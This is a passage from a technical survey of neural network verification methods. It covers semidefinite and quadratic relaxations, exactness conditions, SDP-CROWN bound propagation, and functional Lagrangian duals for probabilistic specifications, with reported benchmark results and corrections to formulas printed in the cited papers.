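On one GPU, a verification problem took up to 15 minutes for a fully connected network and up to 3 hours for a convolutional one, though most finished sooner. This is slow even compared with the iterative linear duals.

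The method also accepts quadratic specifications directly. Dathathri and colleagues tested it on the decoder of a variational autoencoder, a network that turns a short code into an image. The specification limits the squared distance between the original digit image and the decoded one when an attacker perturbs the code. The limit was $40.97$, the median squared distance from an MNIST image to the nearest image with a different label. Interval arithmetic verified half of the test images at a perturbation radius of about $0.01$ (in standard deviations of the code), while the quadratic method verified half at about $0.5$. Up to a radius of $0.1$, the share it verified closely matched the share that survived an attack.

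### A faster relaxation, and when it is exact

A year earlier, Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) had avoided eigenvalues in *Efficient Neural Network Verification with Exactness Characterization*. Their method keeps the quadratic Lagrangian concave in the activations, so a tangent plane at any point lies above it. The plane's maximum over the box has the same simple formula as $f_l$. This maximum is a valid bound for any choice of point, so the search can adjust the point along with the multipliers.

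The Lagrangian is concave if $-H$ is positive semidefinite, meaning it has no negative eigenvalues. A sufficient condition is diagonal dominance, which requires every diagonal entry to be at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. The method computes some multipliers from the others so that this condition always holds. Rescaling the variables first makes the condition less restrictive. For example, the matrix with rows $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 5)$ is positive semidefinite but not diagonally dominant, because $2$ exceeds $1$ in its first row. Scaling the second variable by $0.45$ gives the rows $(1, 0.9)$ and $(0.9, 1.0125)$, which satisfy the condition. For some larger matrices, no rescaling works, and the method then gives a looser bound.

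The loss depended heavily on the network. The table gives bounds on the error rate under attack for three small MNIST networks with $\epsilon = 0.1$. The interior-point figures come from a random subset of 1,000 images.

| Training | Attack (lower bound) | Diagonal dominance | Linear program | Interior-point solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To limit the network's gradient | 14.43% | 16.32% | 97% | 18% |
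| For linear programming bounds | 18.73% | 18.97% | 22% | 20% |
| On attacked images | 9% | 67% | 78% | 20% |

The method took about 130 seconds per image on average, compared with 8,100 for the interior-point solver, but its bound was far weaker on the third network, which is deeper. On three CIFAR-10 networks with about 47,000 hidden units, the method's verified error rates were 5 to 6 percentage points lower than those from linear programming, but were still between 65.4% and 85.4%. The attack error rates were all below 47%.

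The paper also proves that the quadratic relaxation is sometimes exact. Consider a network with one hidden layer, $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b)$, and the specification function $c \cdot y$ on a box of radius $\epsilon$. Let $x^*$ be a local maximum at which no pre-activation is 0. Let $\gamma$ be the gradient there and $s = |Wx^* + b|$ the distance of each pre-activation from its kink. If

$$\mathrm{diag}\!\left(\frac{|\gamma|}{\epsilon}\right) - W^\top \mathrm{diag}\!\left(\frac{\max(c, 0)}{2s}\right) W$$

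is positive semidefinite, then $x^*$ is the global maximum and the relaxation gives its exact value. The condition is easier to satisfy when the gradient is large, the kinks are far away and the perturbation is small.

For $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ on $[-1, 1]$, the maximum is at $x^* = 1$. The gradient and the distance are both 1, so the expression is $1 - \tfrac12$ and the condition holds. In the running example, the gradient is 0 everywhere and the expression is $-1/(2s)$, so the theorem gives no guarantee. This agrees with the bound of $0.5$ found above.

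Dvijotham and colleagues extend the theorem to deeper networks and give a stricter condition under which the diagonally dominant version is also exact. They cite evidence that training on attacked images makes networks more linear near those images, which would help satisfy the conditions. Yet the weakest result in the table is for a network trained this way. The faster method verified only 33% of the images, while the interior-point solver verified about 80%. For many images, either the stricter condition did not hold or the search stopped too early.

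### Smooth networks and small perturbations

The 2018 paper by Dvijotham and colleagues contains two guarantees for networks with smooth activation functions. They cover one hidden layer and inputs within Euclidean distance $\epsilon$ of a centre $\hat{x}$. Write the specification function as $f(x) = \sum_i c_i h(W_i x + b_i)$. Let $\nu$ be the length of its gradient at the centre, and let $\Lambda$ limit how fast the gradient can change. If $\epsilon < \nu / (2\Lambda)$, the repeated step

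$$x \leftarrow \hat{x} + \epsilon\, \frac{\nabla f(x)}{\|\nabla f(x)\|}$$

converges to the global maximum. In such a small ball, the gradient cannot turn far enough to create a misleading local maximum.

For larger perturbations, they replace $f$ with its second-order Taylor approximation. The maximum of a quadratic function over a Euclidean ball is the value of a semidefinite program, and specialised algorithms compute it efficiently. By Taylor's theorem, the result differs from the true maximum by at most $\kappa \epsilon^3$, where

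$$\kappa = \frac16 \sum_i |c_i|\, \eta_i\, \|W_i\|^3$$

and $\eta_i$ bounds the third derivative of the activation function. For a single sigmoid with $\hat{x} = 0$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$, the approximation gives $0.625$, the true maximum is about $0.6225$, and the error limit is about $0.0026$. A sound verifier has to add $\kappa \epsilon^3$ to the approximate maximum, because the approximation can also be too low.

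The printed formulas need two corrections. The formula for $\kappa$ omits the absolute value of $c_i$, so it could give a negative error limit. The semidefinite program represents $zz^\top$ by a matrix $Z$ and limits its trace to $\epsilon$, but the trace stands for $\|z\|^2$, so the limit should be $\epsilon^2$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the printed version allows perturbations of length up to about $0.32$. With $\epsilon > 1$, it excludes some perturbations of length at most $\epsilon$. Dvijotham and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions are too strong for most practical networks.

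### Quadratic penalties that still split by neuron

A quadratic penalty doesn't always couple the neurons. Suppose a layer's $n$ pre-activations lie in a Euclidean ball of radius $\rho$ around 0. The sum of their ReLU outputs is

$$\sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(z_i) = \tfrac12 \sum_i z_i + \tfrac12 \sum_i |z_i|.$$

A method that replaces the ball with a box bounds the last term by $n\rho/2$. Over the ball, the term is at most $\sqrt{n}\,\rho/2$, which is 100 times smaller for 10,000 neurons.

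Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, bring this improvement into bound propagation. For a ball with centre $\hat{z}$, attach one multiplier $\nu > 0$ to the constraint $\|z - \hat{z}\|^2 \le \rho^2$. The penalty contains the square of each $z_i$ but no products of different neurons, so the inner problem still splits. Converted to upper bounds, their result is that for any slopes $a_i$,

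$$\sum_i c_i\, \mathrm{ReLU}(z_i) \ \le\ a \cdot z + \frac12 \left( \nu \left(\rho^2 - \|\hat{z}\|^2\right) + \frac{1}{\nu} \sum_i \phi_i^2 \right),$$

$$\phi_i = \max(c_i - a_i + \nu \hat{z}_i,\ a_i - \nu \hat{z}_i,\ 0).$$

The right-hand side is a linear function of $z$ plus a constant, which a tool such as CROWN can pass on to the previous layer. Each layer needs only one extra parameter.

Chiu and colleagues tested the method on a CIFAR-10 classifier with about 65,000 neurons and Euclidean perturbations. It verified 63.5% of the images in 73 seconds each. Three leading bound propagation tools, including α-CROWN and β-CROWN, verified between 2.5% and 6.0% and took up to 289 seconds. Part of this difference arises because those tools handle Euclidean balls badly. Even multiplying together limits on how much each layer can stretch a perturbation verified 47.5%, with almost no computation.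 The result also doesn't carry over to perturbations limited separately at each pixel, where the input set is already a box.

Network size remains the main obstacle to general semidefinite relaxations. Chiu and colleagues consider them impractical above about 10,000 neurons, even with first-order solvers. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) ranks semidefinite certificates as the strongest among convex relaxations, but notes that large models require approximations or a subset of the constraints.

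Boyer and colleagues reduce the number of programs instead. Their formulation has a variable for each wrong label, and together these variables select the wrong label with the highest score, so one program covers all the labels. With hundreds of labels, solving a separate program for each would take too long. The team also removes neurons that the intermediate bounds fix as active or inactive, but reports that semidefinite relaxations still loosen with depth.

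*Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* (2026) studies certificates that show a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares. For one-layer networks, it proves that polynomials of low degree are enough for the relaxation to be exact when the graph of shared inputs is a matching, in which each node has at most one neighbour.

### Functions as multipliers

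The penalty for an equation $z = x$ need not be linear or quadratic. For any function $\varphi$, the difference $\varphi(z) - \varphi(x)$ is 0 when the equation holds. In the running example, subtract $\varphi(z_1) - \varphi(x)$ for the first neuron and add $\varphi(z_2) - \varphi(x)$ for the second. The terms in $x$ cancel, and the bound is

$$\max_{z_1} \big[\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1) - \varphi(z_1)\big] + \max_{z_2} \big[\varphi(z_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)\big].$$

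The choice $\varphi(z) = z/2$ gives the familiar bound of $0.5$. Adding a quadratic term, $\varphi(z) = z/2 + z^2/2$, lowers the bound to $0.125$, and $\varphi(z) = \mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ gives exactly 0. The two neurons remain separate in all three cases.

*Make Sure You're Unsure* develops this idea for networks and inputs that may be random. Layer $k$ then has a distribution $p_k$ of possible values instead of a single value. For each value $y$ of the next layer, its probability $p_{k+1}(y)$ must equal the probability of getting $y$ by applying the random layer to a value drawn from $p_k$. Each $y$ has its own equation, so the multipliers form a function $\lambda_{k+1}(y)$.

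Suppose the specification is the expected value of some function $c$ of the output. The dual function is then

$$g(\lambda) = \max_{p_0} \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_1(x_1)\big] + \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \max_{x_k} \Big( \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_{k+1}(x_{k+1}) \mid x_k\big] - \lambda_k(x_k) \Big) + \max_{x_K} \big( c(x_K) - \lambda_K(x_K) \big),$$

where $p_0$ ranges over the allowed input distributions. Only the first term still involves a search over distributions. An average never exceeds the largest value, so in the other terms it is enough to search over points. For a deterministic network, linear multipliers give back the 2018 dual, and quadratic ones, with a suitable grouping of layers, give the semidefinite dual.

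Every choice of functions gives a valid upper bound, and one choice is exact. Set $\lambda_K = c$, and work backwards with

$$\lambda_k(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_{k+1}(x_{k+1}) \mid x_k = x\big].$$

Each $\lambda_k(x)$ is then the expected final value of the specification if layer $k$ has value $x$. All later terms of $g$ become 0, and the first term equals the true maximum.

Verification remains hard. In a deterministic network, the optimal $\lambda_1$ is the whole remaining network, and the first term requires maximizing it over all allowed inputs. The optimal functions are simple to write down, but evaluating the dual function with them means solving the original NP-hard problem. In practice, one chooses a restricted family of functions whose inner problems can be solved exactly or given good upper bounds, since the final evaluation has to be exact or an overestimate.

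### A worked bound, corrected

The paper illustrates the framework with a random input $X_0$ that has mean 0, variance 1 and values in $[-1, 1]$. Given $X_0$, the variable $X_1$ follows a normal distribution with mean $X_0^2$ and variance 1, truncated to $[0, 1]$. The task is to bound the expected value of $e^{-X_1}$. Using only the range of $X_1$ gives a bound of 1, and the paper reports a bound of about $0.37$ with linear multipliers.

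The figure of $0.37$ is not a valid bound. The conditions on $X_0$ force it to be $-1$ or $1$, so $X_0^2$ is always 1. The calculation then takes 1 as the mean of $X_1$, but cutting the distribution off at 1 lowers its mean to about $0.54$. The true expected value is $e^{-1/2} \approx 0.61$. With the correct mean, the best linear multiplier gives

$$1 - (1 - e^{-1}) \cdot 0.54 \approx 0.66.$$

This is still much better than 1, and the multiplier function $\lambda_1(x) = e^{-x}$ gives the exact value.

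### Verifying probabilistic specifications

Most of the paper's experiments use linear multipliers. One task is to detect images unlike the training data by the network's low confidence, even when an attacker perturbs them. Such detectors are usually scored by the area under the curve (AUC), which is 100% if the detector separates the two kinds of image perfectly. Verified upper bounds on the network's confidence under attack give a guaranteed minimum AUC. For a large CIFAR-10 network with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons, bound propagation guaranteed nothing, while the Lagrangian method guaranteed an AUC of at least 29.5%. An actual attack lowered the AUC only to 67.4%, which left a wide gap between the guarantee and the attack result.

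For Bayesian neural networks trained on MNIST, the tighter bounds raised the share of images certified as robust from 60.2% to 74.6% on a network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons, but only from 39.4% to 42.4% on the largest two-layer network. Computing them took over 500 seconds longer than the baseline, which took about 17 seconds.

Another experiment tests nonlinear multipliers directly. The input noise has an unknown distribution, but each pixel's noise stays within $\pm 0.04$ and satisfies

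$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{t\omega}\big] \le e^{\sigma^2 t^2 / 2} \quad \text{for every } t, \qquad \sigma = 0.1.$$

A linear multiplier for the first layer can use only the mean of the noise. Adding an exponential term lets the bound use the inequality above. The guaranteed AUC was 5.4% with bound propagation, 5.6% with linear multipliers and 23.2% with the exponential term.

The gain probably comes from assuming that the noise in different pixels is independent. By Hoeffding's lemma, any noise with mean 0 and values within $\pm 0.04$ satisfies the inequality with $\sigma = 0.04$, so the condition with $\sigma = 0.1$ adds nothing beyond the zero mean, which the linear multipliers also use. Independence lets the exponential term account for how rarely noise in many pixels pushes the output in the same direction.

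Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, compute a guaranteed range for the probability that the output is safe under a known input distribution, without using multipliers. They sample near the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs, use regression trees to divide the input space into regions, and refine the regions step by step. The functional dual can instead cover a whole set of input distributions at once.
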